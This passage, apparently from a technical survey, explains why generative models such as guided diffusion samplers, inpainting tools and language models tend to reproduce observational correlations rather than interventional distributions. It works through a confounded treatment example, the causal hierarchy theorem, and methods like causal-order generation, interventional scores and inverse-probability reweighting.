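Suppose each image shows only how ill a patient in the illness example was before treatment, and we ask for treated patients. With γ = 1, the share of severe cases is 0.80, as before. With γ = 2, which squares the evidence (the treatment rates of 0.8 for severe and 0.2 for mild cases), it becomes

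0.5 × 0.8² / (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.2²) = 0.64 / 0.68 ≈ 0.94

The interventional share is still 0.50. The table also gives the results for a second model, whose images show only whether the patient recovered.

| | Severe cases, treated | Recovery, treated | Recovery, untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| γ = 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| γ = 2 | 0.94 | 0.40 | 0.78 |
| γ = 3 | 0.98 | 0.31 | 0.85 |
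| Intervention | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

Guidance at γ = 2 nearly doubles the apparent harm of the treatment, from 0.20 to 0.38. Turning guidance off at γ = 0 gives the right share of severe cases, but only because the sampler then ignores the condition, which also removes the treatment's real effect on recovery.

Real guided samplers follow these numbers only approximately. Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024) prove in *What does guidance do?* that guidance does not sample from the tilted distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024) show this in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* for the standard samplers DDPM, which adds fresh noise as it goes, and DDIM, which in its usual form does not. This happens because guidance tilts the distribution separately at each noise level. Adding noise to a tilted distribution generally gives a different result from tilting a noisy one,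 so the steps do not lead back to the tilted distribution of clean images. *What Exactly Does Guidance Do in Masked Discrete Diffusion Models* (2025) finds a similar mismatch in models that fill in blanked-out symbols instead of removing noise.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance*, calculate exactly what guidance produces in a simple case. The conditional distribution consists of several clusters of the same shape, and the unconditional one is a single cluster of that shape, centred at a point equally far from all the conditional clusters. Guidance exaggerates features by moving each conditional cluster away from that point, in proportion to γ. It also reduces variety by concentrating the samples around one point, the image that the sampler produces when its starting noise is zero. Pfrommer and colleagues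 find both effects in large image models. So the 0.94 shows which way guidance pushes the samples, but not what a particular system will produce.

Roos and colleagues tested models trained on coloured digits and on faces in which most people labelled "young" were women and most labelled "old" were men. The stronger the guidance, the more often the samples showed the usual pairing. The pairing was more common than in the training data when guidance was strong, and less common when guidance was weak and there were few denoising steps.

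Like guidance, the number of sampling steps matters. When Roos and colleagues asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for portraits of a lawyer, the share showing the gender associated with the job varied between 0.949 and 0.987, depending on the number of steps. They suspect that taking few steps causes numerical errors, which push some samples into rare combinations. Such errors may weaken a correlation, but they don't turn a conditional sample into an interventional one, because they are unrelated to how X came to take its values.

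Guidance can also distort samples from a model that has the right causal graph. Xia and colleagues study systems that regenerate a photograph of a person with one attribute changed. These systems condition on all the person's attributes, and a single guidance strength γ amplifies all of them, including those that should stay the same. Xia and colleagues therefore use separate guidance strengths for the changed and unchanged attributes.

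### Fixing part of an image and filling in the rest

Some image tools let the user fix part of a picture and have the model generate the rest. *RePaint* (2022) does this with a diffusion model trained without any condition. Each step has three parts:

1. Take the known pixels from the given image and add the amount of noise that belongs to the current step.
2. Apply the model's denoising step to the whole of the previous noisy image, and keep the result for the unknown pixels.
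3. Join the two sets of pixels.

Holding some pixels of an image at chosen values while a diffusion model samples the rest is conditioning, although it resembles an intervention because the user sets those pixels regardless of what the model would have put there. The denoising step uses the fixed pixels when it updates the others, and it learned from images in which all the pixels arose together. *Practical and Asymptotically Exact Conditional Sampling in Diffusion Models* (2023) defines the task as observing some dimensions of an image and sampling the others.

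The coin shown on two screens makes the inference visible in a formula. Let each training image have two pixels, one per screen, with the value 1 for heads and −1 for tails. The only images are then (1, 1) and (−1, −1), equally often. If a and b are the noisy values of the left and right pixels, Bayes' rule gives the denoised estimate of the right pixel as

tanh((a + b) / σ²)

where tanh is a function that rises from −1 to 1. Fixing the left pixel at 1 centres a on 1, which pushes the estimate for the right pixel towards 1. If someone rewired the left screen instead, its value would say nothing about the coin. The correct estimate would be tanh(b / σ²), and the right pixel would end up at 1 or −1 with equal probability.

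*Causality-Encoded Diffusion Models for Interventional Sampling and Edge Inference* also holds the chosen variable fixed throughout sampling, but updates each of the others using only its direct causes. Whether the correlation gets in therefore depends on which variables those updates use. Sakurai and Yamanishi (2026), in *Overcoming Spurious Correlations in Conditional Diffusion Models via Doubly Robust Target Correction*, group guidance and filling-in together because both rely on the joint distribution of condition and output in the training data, and so reproduce its spurious correlations. If a user painted a moustache onto a woman's portrait and had a model regenerate the rest of the face, we should expect the result to look like a man.

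### The order of statements in a text

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text before it. Once x appears, it can influence everything that follows but nothing that came earlier. Suppose a model has learned perfectly from case notes about the patients in the illness example, and we want to know how patients do with treatment. The answer depends on who writes what, and in which order:

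| Procedure | Severe cases | Recovery |
|---|---|---|
| The model writes the severity, the user writes "treated", the model writes the outcome | 50% | 65% |
| The user writes "treated", the model writes the severity and then the outcome | 80% | 50% |
| The user writes "treated", the model writes the outcome | 80%, unstated | 50% |

In the first procedure, the model draws the severity from P(u) before the text mentions any treatment. The user then overrides the doctor's choice, and the model draws the outcome from P(y | x, u). These are the steps of the truncated factorisation, so the samples are interventional. In the second procedure, the model draws the severity from P(u | x). In the third, the text never mentions the severity, but the probabilities for the outcome still average over it, weighted by P(u | x).

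Filtering can let the correlation in even when the confounder is stated first. Suppose the model writes complete notes, with severity before treatment, and the user keeps only those that say "treated". This is rejection sampling, and 80% of the remaining notes describe severe cases. The first procedure also fails if another confounder, such as age, is missing from the text before "treated", because the model can then infer it from the treatment. A title such as "Notes on a treated patient" would cause the same problem because it mentions x before the confounders.

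*Language Models as Causal Effect Generators* (Bynum and Cho, 2024) turns the first procedure into a general method. The user supplies a causal graph and a list of possible phrases for each variable. The language model chooses a phrase for each variable in causal order, given only the phrases chosen for that variable's direct causes. To intervene, the user replaces one of the chosen phrases.

In one example, the weather influences both whether a runner goes to the gym or runs outside and whether the runner's marathon time improves. The graph has no arrow from the gym to the marathon, so the model is given the weather but not the gym when it generates the marathon result. Intervening to send the runner to the gym therefore cannot change that result. A model that just continued a sentence about going to the gym could treat the gym as evidence of bad weather.

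The samples follow the user's graph whether or not the graph is correct. In a second version, Bynum and Cho make the weather an effect of the gym and the marathon time, and the correlations in the generated data change to match. The probabilities for each phrase also come from a model trained on ordinary text, which Bynum and Cho describe as a common ancestor of all the variables. A phrase such as "the weather outside is cold" may suggest a season or a country, and either could affect the next variable even if it isn't in the graph.

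Writing x into a prompt intervenes on the text, because the user chooses the words regardless of what the model would have written, but it does not necessarily intervene on the world the text describes. The model learned from notes in which "treated" appeared because a doctor had decided to treat someone, and it continues the prompt as it would continue such a note. The word therefore remains evidence about the patient's illness, even though no doctor made a decision. The same problem arises when researchers prompt a model to answer as a person with particular traits.

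A model may also fail to follow the value the user sets. *FAST* (Chai, Pryzant and colleagues, 2022) trained BART, a small language model by current standards, to write headlines. Its input was a code for "short" or "long", followed by a news article. Articles on some topics tended to have longer headlines, and a classifier that saw only the article guessed the headline's length category correctly 73% of the time, compared with 64% for always guessing the more common category. The headline model produced the requested length 89.6% of the time when the request matched the original headline's length, but only 64.1% of the time when it did not.

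Perfect learning would have prevented this failure, but it would not remove the confounding in the illness example. The code always matched the headline's length in the training data, so a model that had learned this relationship perfectly would have produced a headline of the specified length for every article. In the patients' records, treatment and severity really are correlated, so a model that learned the records perfectly would reproduce that correlation.

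## Can more data or a larger model make conditional samples interventional?

Training on more data and using a larger model bring a generative model closer to the distribution of its training data. If those data are observational, its conditional samples approach P(y | x), and any difference between P(y | x) and P(y | do(x)) remains. In the illness example, 50% of treated patients recover in the records, but 65% would recover if doctors treated everyone. A recovery rate estimated from ten treated patients has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, so it could easily land near 65% by chance. With a million treated patients, the standard error falls to 0.05 percentage points and the estimate will be very close to 50%.

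Better training can even make a model better at inferring shared causes, the inference that introduces the correlation into conditional samples. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) finds that small transformers trained to predict sequences learn to accumulate evidence about hidden shared causes, and can do so in contexts that were not in their training data.

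### Two models that fit the same data

We can compare the coin shown on two screens with a second set-up, in which the first screen shows a random result and the second copies it.

| | Model A: a coin sets both | Model B: X sets Y |
|---|---|---|
| Equations | U is a fair coin, X = U, Y = U | X is a fair coin, Y = X |
| Recorded pairs | (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often | (0, 0) and (1, 1), equally often |
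| P(Y=1 \| X=1) | 1 | 1 |
| P(Y=1 \| do(X=1)) | ½ | 1 |

Training a generative model usually means minimising the average negative log probability of the data, which for a large dataset is

−Σ P(x, y) log q(x, y)

where q is the model's distribution. P is the same in both worlds, so every q has the same loss in both. This is equally true of any other loss that depends only on the recorded pairs. Whatever the network's size, the training procedure must therefore give the same answer in both worlds to the question of how often Y = 1 after someone sets X to 1. If that answer is p, it is off by |p − ½| in world A and by |1 − p| in world B. The two errors add up to at least ½, so one of them is at least ¼.

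There are many more candidates than these two. If the second screen copies the first with probability λ and otherwise shows the coin, the recorded pairs stay the same, but P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) becomes ½ + λ/2, which can be anything from ½ to 1 depending on λ.

Even if neural networks favor simple explanations, that bias leads to the same choice in both worlds, so it can be right in only one of them. Relying on it means assuming that certain kinds of world are more common, and more recordings of the same two screens do not make that assumption more likely to be true. Some researchers make the assumption explicit by training on artificial worlds. *Evidence-Type Competition* (Xun, 2026) mentions one such system, Do-PFN, which predicts the results of interventions from observational data. If half the training worlds were like A and half like B, the best prediction for P(Y=1 | do(X=1)) would be ¾,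 which is wrong in both.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* that the problem is general. Their theorem covers SCMs without cycles over a finite set of recorded variables, each with finitely many values, and allows hidden causes. Pearl's three levels, from lowest to highest, are observation, intervention and counterfactuals. For a given SCM, a higher level *collapses* to a lower one if every SCM that matches the given one on all facts at the lower level also matches it on all those at the higher level.

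The *causal hierarchy theorem* states that the SCMs for which any collapse occurs form a set of measure zero, so an SCM drawn at random from any smooth distribution would have zero probability of a collapse. The measure is the Lebesgue measure, after an encoding that treats SCMs as the same if they agree on all counterfactual facts.

The word "almost" is needed only for the step from interventions to counterfactuals. In model B, for example, experiments also settle the counterfactuals, because Y always equals X. But observational facts never determine all the interventional ones. The proof has two cases. In the first, some recorded variable affects another. We can then build a different SCM that fits the data equally well, as model A does when B is the truth, but in which one hidden cause sets all the variables and none of them affects any other.

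Given a model in which no recorded variable affects another, we can build a rival model that adds an effect but produces the same data. Bareinboim and colleagues give an example in which treatment and recovery are uncorrelated. In one model, the treatment does nothing and half the patients recover. In the rival model, each patient has two hidden traits, set by two fair coin flips, and doctors treat exactly those patients whose flips match. Patients whose first flip is heads recover with or without treatment. Treatment would also cure patients with tails and then heads, but they never get it because their flips don't match. Treating everyone would raise the recovery rate to ¾.

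Ibeling and Icard prove a topological version, which also has no exceptions for the step from observation to intervention. For the step from interventions to counterfactuals, the exceptions form a *meagre* set, a countable union of nowhere dense sets. A meagre set contains no non-empty open set, and in their topology the open sets are exactly the hypotheses that statistical tests could verify with unlimited data. So even ideal experiments could not verify an assumption that would let us infer counterfactuals in general. The coin models are a simpler example of the same limit for the step from observation to intervention, since any test on the recorded pairs would accept A exactly as often as B.

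The theorem applies when we assume almost nothing about how the data arose, and Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading it as a general impossibility result for causal inference. Anyone who can rule out some SCMs in advance may be able to infer more from the same data. For example, Ibeling and Icard note that observational data determine the whole causal model if there are no hidden shared causes, all the relationships are linear and the noise does not follow a normal distribution.

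### What networks can express and what they can learn

Neural networks can approximate practically any function, and *The Causal-Neural Connection* (Xia, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows that a large enough network can represent the true SCM, but that observational data are not enough for it to learn that SCM. The paper defines a *neural causal model* as an SCM in which a neural network computes each variable from its direct causes and from random numbers between 0 and 1. Two networks can share a random number, which then acts as a hidden confounder.

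Xia and colleagues prove that for every SCM of the kind described above, some neural causal model matches it on all three levels. They also prove that the causal hierarchy theorem still applies, so for almost every SCM, some neural causal models reproduce the observational distribution perfectly but give the wrong results for interventions.

Both coin models are easy to build this way. If the networks for X and Y share a random number and output 1 whenever it exceeds ½, the result is model A. If only the network for X receives the number and the network for Y copies X, the result is model B. Both have the lowest possible loss, so the data can't distinguish between them. Both remain possible when the networks are larger.

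### What a causal graph adds

P(y | do(x)) is *identifiable* from a causal graph and an observational distribution if every SCM with that graph and that distribution gives the same P(y | do(x)). Most of the information in the graph is in its missing arrows. If the graph has an arrow from X to Y and no hidden common cause, it rules out model A, and the answer for the coin data is 1. If it has a hidden common cause and no arrow from X to Y, it rules out model B, and the answer is ½.

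These arrows have to represent causes. A graph that records only which variables are independent is not enough, as Bareinboim and colleagues show with a chain of three variables. Suppose X is a fair coin, Z copies X, and Y copies Z, each copy having a 10% error rate. Setting X to 1 gives Y = 1 with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If Y is the fair coin instead, and the copying runs from Y to Z to X, the data have the same distribution, but setting X to 1 leaves the probability that Y = 1 at 0.5.

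If the causal graph is correct, the data include all the shared causes, and the relevant combinations of values occur in the data, the truncated factorisation identifies every interventional distribution. If some shared causes are hidden, only some interventional distributions are identifiable.

The simplest failure occurs when X and Y share a hidden cause and X also causes Y. Bareinboim and colleagues construct two SCMs with this graph, which we can describe as hospitals. In both hospitals' records, half the patients receive a treatment, and ¼ of the treated and ⅘ of the untreated recover. In the first hospital, every untreated patient would recover if treated, so treating all patients would give a recovery rate of ½ × ¼ + ½ × 1 = ⅝. In the second, only ¼ of the untreated patients would recover if treated, so the rate would be ¼. Because the hospitals have the same graph and the same recovery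 rates in their records, we cannot use these to tell which hospital we are in.

If the interventional answer is identifiable, the learned equations don't have to be the true ones. Xia and colleagues prove that, in that case, any neural causal model with the right graph and observational distribution gives the correct answer when we replace its equation for X with a constant. They also give an algorithm that decides whether an answer is identifiable.

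More data and larger models become useful at this point because they reduce the error in estimating a quantity that the data determine. *Counterfactual reasoning* (2025) offers some evidence that they help with causal questions when the structure is favourable. In controlled tasks, it finds that transformers can answer counterfactual questions from examples in their input, and that the model's depth and the variety of its pretraining data are key to performance.

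### Training text also reports experiments

The impossibility result applies to observational data, but much of the text used to train language models is not purely observational. Internet text includes clinical trials, laboratory reports and accounts of people fixing software by changing one thing at a time. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the results in a scientific paper remain experimental even for someone who only reads about them. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) notes that textbooks contain many statements about interventions, such as what happens to a chain of oscillators when someone holds the middle one still.

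This suggests a way for a conditional model to give interventional answers. Let R record how each case got its value of X, and suppose that R = randomised means a lottery decided. Among the randomised cases, X then reveals nothing about the confounders, so P(u | x, R = randomised) = P(u | R = randomised). If taking part in an experiment doesn't otherwise change the outcome, then

P(y | x, R = randomised) = Σᵤ P(y | x, u) P(u | R = randomised)

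which is P(y | do(x)) for the population in the experiment. The model is still only conditioning, but on a fact that makes the conditional and interventional distributions equal.

Suppose 10% of the records in the illness example come from a trial that treated half its patients at random, and the rest come from ordinary care. The recovery rate among all treated patients is then 0.9 × 0.50 + 0.1 × 0.65 = 0.515. A model that has learned the combined records will give this rate if we ask for treated patients, and 0.65 if we ask for treated patients *in the trial*. Adding trial data without using R in the query moves the answer only part of the way from 0.50 to 0.65. Even if half the records came from the trial, the answer would be 0.575.

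This does not contradict the causal hierarchy theorem. We cannot tell from the data alone whether the label "randomised" is accurate, because a different SCM could produce the same records with doctors choosing the patients in both groups. The method still relies on causal assumptions, including that R correctly identifies the randomised records.

The first is coverage, meaning that the training data must include a report of the experiment on a relevant population. Suppose only 30% of the trial's patients are severe cases, compared with 50% in the hospital. The model would correctly reproduce the trial's recovery rate for treated patients, 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.75, but the hospital should expect 0.65. Selective publication causes a similar problem, because experiments with striking results are more likely to end up in the training data.

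The labels must also be correct, and the query must include them. If 20% of the treated patients labelled "randomised" came from ordinary care, the answer would fall from 0.65 to 0.62. Text seldom states R explicitly, so a model has to infer from the wording whether the author ran an experiment or noticed a correlation, and authors often describe both as "effects". One way to include R in the query is to say in the prompt that X was assigned at random.

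Finally, to answer questions about experiments nobody has reported, a model must generalise from reported ones, and the formula does not guarantee that it can.

### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

Lampinen and colleagues tested what an agent can learn about causes by imitation alone. They trained an agent to imitate an expert working with systems of five variables, each with a new causal graph. The expert first intervened on every variable in turn to learn the graph, then set whichever variable would best raise a given target. In the training examples, the variable D never affected E, even indirectly, but in the test D was the strongest influence on E.

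The agent still earned close to the maximum reward. Its choices matched the expert's much better than they matched rules based on correlations or on repeating the most successful experiment. A second version had ten variables, of which only five mattered in any one episode. The agent also learned to experiment on the right five in combinations that had not appeared in training.

These results count against the view that a passively trained system can only repeat causal facts from its training data. However, the agent learned a method for finding out what causes what, and it had to intervene in the new system to use it. A generative model asked to "give me Y with X set to 1" cannot intervene, so it could use such a method only if someone put the results of experiments in its input.

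Explanations can also supply missing causal information. In another task, the rewarded object always had a unique colour, shape and texture, so agents could not tell from the examples which property mattered. Agents that also learned to predict explanations about shape later chose objects by shape when the unique colour, shape and texture no longer belonged to the same object. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that such explanations could provide the reference to the world outside the data that Pearl says these systems lack.

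They also gave Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, four worked examples of a similar task in which the relevant property was always one of the same two properties. The model could then find the relevant property when it was the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning. Lampinen and colleagues caution that their causal graphs were small, and they expect active training to give more robust results.

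### When observations and experiments conflict

Xun tested whether a larger share of experimental data in training is enough for a model to learn the direction of an effect. The study trained small transformers, with about 26 million parameters, on artificial worlds of 5 to 12 variables. Each input contained a few records from one world, followed by a question about Y after setting X. The test used worlds in which raising X increases Y, but a hidden confounder makes the observed correlation between them negative.

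Xun first gave the models only observational records as input and varied the share of interventional examples in training from 0 to 100%. As that share rose, the models did not get the direction of the effect right more often. They were right in 50% of worlds when trained with no interventional examples and in 40% when trained only on interventional examples. The effects they predicted became larger, but in the wrong direction.

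This failure is less surprising than it may seem. When the confounder is hidden, the observational records do not determine the effect, so no amount of training could guarantee the right answer. A more revealing comparison keeps training fully interventional and changes which records the models receive:

| Records in the input | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
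| Observational only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Both kinds | 18 | 13 | 19 |
| Interventional only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The table shows counts out of 50 worlds. In the second row, the input contained experiments on X, yet the model often followed the observed correlation. Doubling the experimental records from two to four did not help, but reducing the observational ones did. With four experimental records, the model was right in 31 of 37 worlds when there was one observational record and in 17 when there were four. Xun's explanation is that only a few pairs of variables in each world were confounded, so copying the correlation usually worked in training.

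The problem persisted in a model with 0.93 billion parameters, which got the direction wrong in 14 of 44 worlds with both kinds of record, compared with 3 of 50 with experiments alone. The larger models also predicted much smaller effects, for reasons Xun could not determine. Even these models are tiny by current standards. The results therefore show that a model can follow correlations over correctly labelled experiments, but not how often this happens in large language models.

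A model's prediction for an experiment nobody has reported can depend heavily on the experiments in its training data. In another of Xun's tests, X had a positive effect on Y in every training world. When the models were then tested on worlds adapted from CLadder, a benchmark of causal questions, they predicted a positive effect in 96.3% of the cases where it was negative. Retraining with both signs fixed this bias in worlds like those used for training, at least when the input contained only experiments, but the models still tended to answer "positive" on CLadder.

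### Do language models know the observational distribution?

So far we have mostly assumed that a model has learned P(y | x) correctly. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested this against ten datasets on the US population, covering subjects such as health, income, education and crime. The benchmark has 169 tasks. In one, a model is asked whether a person of a given age has ever used marijuana, and the probabilities it assigns to "yes" and "no" are compared with the survey figures. Models were also asked to state such probabilities directly.

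A score of 0 means a model does no better than a baseline that uses no information about the probabilities, such as treating all answers as equally likely. A score of 100 means its distribution is statistically indistinguishable from the data. Scores in between show how much of the baseline's error the model removes, where error is measured by a distance proportional to total variation distance.

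| Best average score, out of 100 | One characteristic given | Two to five characteristics given |
|---|---|---|
| Answering the question | 22 | 17 |
| Stating the probability | 41 | 33 |

These scores are for models with downloadable weights. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better, but still poorly, on the 63 tasks that Plečko and colleagues gave them. A baseline that gives the overall rate for every subgroup scores 46. Measured against that baseline, all the models would score close to 0. Web access did not help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored 0, and fine-tuning models on samples from the datasets brought only limited gains. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

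Plečko and colleagues argue that these errors undermine interventional answers too. They conclude that if a model's observational distribution is wrong, its answers about interventions aren't guaranteed to be right, because even a correct causal graph needs the right probabilities. In the illness example, a model that assigns a 70% probability to severe cases would predict a recovery rate of 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.55 under treatment, instead of 0.65.

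The argument is sound for a model that calculates effects from observational probabilities and a graph, but answers without a guarantee can still be right. For example, if a model is wrong only about how often doctors treat severe cases, its P(y | x) will be wrong, but the truncated factorisation drops that factor, so P(y | do(x)) can still be right. A model may also have learned a trial's result directly from a report. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that neither observational nor interventional distributions determine the other. A model could therefore predict a treatment's effect exactly and still be wrong about how often treated patients recover in ordinary care.

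## How can a model sample interventions when the shared causes are recorded?

When the records include all the shared causes, the truncated factorisation gives the interventional distribution as the average of P(y | x, u) over P(u). A model can sample from this distribution by generating every variable in causal order but setting X to x, or by drawing only the confounders from P(u) and then generating Y from P(y | x, u). It can also train on reweighted records, so that it doesn't need the confounders when it generates samples. In the illness example, each method should give a recovery rate of 0.65 under treatment, compared with 0.50 among treated patients in the records.

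### One generator for each variable

*CausalGAN* is an early system that generates variables in causal order. It uses generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces samples and another is trained to tell them apart from real data. For each label, such as "male" or "mustache", a network computes the label from random noise and the labels that cause it. A second generator then turns all the labels into a face. To intervene on "mustache", the user replaces that network's output with 1 and leaves the rest of the system unchanged. Setting "mustache" does not affect "male", so the faces include women.

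Earlier image generators chose their labels independently, which amounts to assuming a graph with no arrows between labels. Such a generator would also produce women with mustaches when a user sets the mustache label, but it would get other interventions wrong. If the user instead sets the sex to female, some of the women will have mustaches. With the correct graph, none of them will, because intervening on sex leaves the arrow from sex to mustache in place.

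*Causality-Encoded Diffusion Models for Interventional Sampling and Edge Inference* applies the same idea to diffusion. It trains a separate score network for each variable, or for each group of variables that belong together. The network receives the variable's own noisy value, the noise level and the finished values of the direct causes. Sampling then has three steps:

1. Put the variables in causal order.
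2. If the user has set a variable, insert the chosen value.
3. Otherwise, start the variable from noise and denoise it completely, holding its direct causes at their finished values.

For the patients, this sampler generates the severity before any treatment exists, inserts "treated" and then denoises the outcome given both.

Small networks that take only direct causes as inputs also need less data. The paper proves that the total variation distance between the samples and the true distribution shrinks at least as fast as n^(−β/(q+2β)), up to logarithmic factors. Here n is the number of training records, β measures how smooth the densities are, and q is the largest combined number of dimensions of any variable and its direct causes. For example, if 30 measurements form six groups of five and each group depends only on the one before it, then q = 10. With β = 2, the bound shrinks as n^(−1/7),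 so halving it takes 2⁷ = 128 times as much data. If each group depended on all the earlier ones, q would be 30, and halving the bound would take 2¹⁷, or about 131,000, times as much. For interventions the bound has an extra factor, which can be large if the chosen value puts the system in a region that the training data rarely cover.

The paper tests the sampler on simulated data of this kind, setting two of the six groups and comparing the rest with 5,000 samples from the true interventional distribution. The causality-encoded model usually came closest, though it had the advantage of being given the graph that generated the data. RePaint, which holds the chosen values fixed and uses a standard diffusion model to fill in the others, did especially badly when the first group caused all the rest. In that graph, setting two of the effects should not change any other group, but RePaint uses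 their values to infer the common cause.

Language models can follow the same procedure without any new training. Bynum and Cho's sampler joins the phrases already chosen for a variable's direct causes, computes the probability of each phrase on the user's list as a continuation, and divides each probability by their sum. Suppose that after "The weather outside is cold", the model gives "I owe it to myself to go to the gym" a probability of 0.003 and "I owe it to myself to go for a run outside" a probability of 0.001. The sampler then picks the gym 75% of the time.

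Bynum and Cho tested this with GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, by generating 1,000 observations from each version of the marathon example. As expected, holding the weather fixed weakened the correlation between where a runner trains and their marathon time when the weather was a confounder, and strengthened it when the weather was a collider.

They also generated each runner's result under both kinds of training, which gave them the true effect. They then used a standard prediction method to estimate this effect from the observational data alone. Including the weather made the estimates more accurate when the weather was a confounder, but not when it was a collider.

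The language model's training text is also a shared cause of the variables. This text is the same for every sample from a single fixed model, so it cannot by itself make two variables correlate across samples. But it does determine the model's probabilities, so if writers who mention cold weather differ in other ways from those who mention heat, the weather's apparent effect in the samples will include the effects of those other differences.

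In a chain of generators, errors from one can also carry over to the next. *DoubleGen* identifies this as a particular problem when the confounder is complicated, such as an image, because every error in generating it affects the outcome.

### Drawing the confounders from the whole population

If the records contain the confounders, we don't need a model to generate them. We can pick a random record from the whole dataset, whatever its value of X, and copy only its confounders. A generator trained to sample from P(y | x, u) then produces the outcome. To sample from P(y | x) instead, we would pick only among records with X = x.

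Hu and Li built a text generator on this principle in 2021. They trained it on the reviews and biographies described earlier, in which sentiment is correlated with the type of business and gender with occupation. They recorded the type of business for less than 2% of the reviews, so they could not copy it from a random record. Their model instead represents the confounder as a list of hidden numbers, z. A network infers z from the text, the requested attribute and the confounder's label, if there is one. A small additional generator learns the distribution of z over all the training examples. To write a positive review, the system draws z from this distribution and then generates text from z and "positive".

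| | Attribute correct, ordinary model | Attribute correct, Hu and Li | Usual pairing, ordinary model | Usual pairing, Hu and Li |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 79.1% | 96.3% | 78.7% | 59.8% |
| Biographies | 95.5% | 99.2% | 84.7% | 62.4% |

The last two columns show how often the samples had the pairing that dominates the training data, such as positive sentiment with restaurants. Without any correlation, the rate would be 50%. If we correct for the classifiers' errors under the same assumptions as before, the method lowers the true rate from about 91% to 64% for reviews and from about 93% to 66% for biographies, which removes most of the correlation but not all of it. The biographies also became less fluent by an automatic measure, although human raters saw only a small difference from a stronger baseline.

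Drawing z from the right distribution helps only if z represents the confounder. Under Hu and Li's full training objective, the model rewrites each text with the opposite attribute and is penalised if z changes or if the type of business can no longer be predicted from z. Without these two penalties, the usual pairing rose to 89.2% of the reviews, worse than in the ordinary model. The sampling formula was the same, but z evidently no longer separated the type of business from the sentiment.

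### The interventional score

A diffusion model can also average over the confounders while it denoises. The added noise affects only the image, so the noisy interventional distribution mixes the same components as the clean one, with the same weights:

p(yₜ | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(u) p(yₜ | x, u)

The score is the gradient of the logarithm of this sum. The gradient of log f equals the gradient of f divided by f, and the gradient of each p(yₜ | x, u) is p(yₜ | x, u) times its own score, s(yₜ | x, u). This gives

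s(yₜ | do(x)) = Σᵤ wᵤ s(yₜ | x, u), with wᵤ proportional to P(u) p(yₜ | x, u)

where the weights wᵤ add up to 1. The ordinary conditional score is the same average with P(u | x) in place of P(u).

The weights change as the image becomes less noisy. At first yₜ is pure noise, so the weight on severe illness is 0.5 for the interventional score and 0.8 for the conditional one. Suppose the image later becomes three times as probable for a severe case as for a mild one. The interventional weight is then 0.5 × 3 / (0.5 × 3 + 0.5) = 0.75, while the conditional weight is 0.8 × 3 / (0.8 × 3 + 0.2) ≈ 0.92.

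The weights must change during sampling so that each image comes to match one kind of patient. If they stayed fixed at P(u), the averaged score would be the score of a geometric mean of the distributions, which favours images that are plausible for mild and severe patients at once.

Diffusion models do not readily provide the density p(yₜ | x, u). Instead, one can train a classifier on the records to estimate P(u | yₜ, x), divide its output by P(x | u), and rescale the results to sum to 1. Without the division, the sampler would draw from the ordinary conditional distribution. A simpler method is to draw u once from P(u) and follow s(yₜ | x, u) from start to finish. With exact scores, this gives the same distribution and needs only one network evaluation per step.

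*Causal Time Series Generation via Diffusion Models* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2025) derives the interventional score for sequences such as traffic counts. In its example, summer holidays bring both hot weather and light traffic near schools, so a conditional model may learn that heat reduces traffic. Because the records do not label the holidays, the paper's model learns a small set of "environments" to represent such influences, and a network estimates each environment's weight from the noisy sequence and the temperature.

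The derivation uses P(u), but the sampler seems to use P(u | x). It takes its weights directly from the network, which is trained on recorded pairs of temperature and traffic. Holidays and heat tend to occur together in these pairs, so an accurate estimate of the probability of a holiday is proportional to P(u | x) p(yₜ | x, u). The published procedure does not divide by P(x | u), which would remove the evidence that temperature provides about holidays. The more accurate the network is, the closer the samples are to ordinary conditional samples.

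The training objective leads to the same conclusion, because it fits the weighted sum of predictions to the noise in recorded sequences. If the weights depend only on the noisy sequence and the temperature, as they do during sampling, the best-fitting sum is the conditional score, whatever environments the model has learned. In practice the weights may match neither formula, because training also pushes the network to use all the environments about equally often.

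The model of Xia and colleagues scored best in 14 of 16 comparisons with five other generators on four datasets. The comparisons measured how well samples matched held-out data after a change of environment. The results suggest that the learned environments are useful but do not show that the samples follow P(y | do(x)).

### Reweighting the training data

A third approach corrects the data before the generator sees them. Since P(y, x, u) = P(u) P(x | u) P(y | x, u), the interventional distribution is also

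P(y | do(x)) = Σᵤ P(y, x, u) / P(x | u)

Each record with X = x therefore counts 1/P(x | u) times. Among 1,000 patients in the illness example, doctors treat 400 severe and 100 mild cases:

| Treated patients | Number | Weight | Weighted number | Weighted recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 400 | 1/0.8 = 1.25 | 500 | 200 |
| Mild | 100 | 1/0.2 = 5 | 500 | 450 |

The weighted recovery rate is 650/1,000 = 0.65. To train a generative model this way, we multiply each example's loss by its weight. The trained model takes only noise as input, because the weights already give the confounders their population proportions.

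Hu and Li propose that similar weights could correct pretrained language models, but they do not test this. We would generate samples from P(y | x), infer the confounder u behind each one, and resample them with weights proportional to 1/P(x | u).

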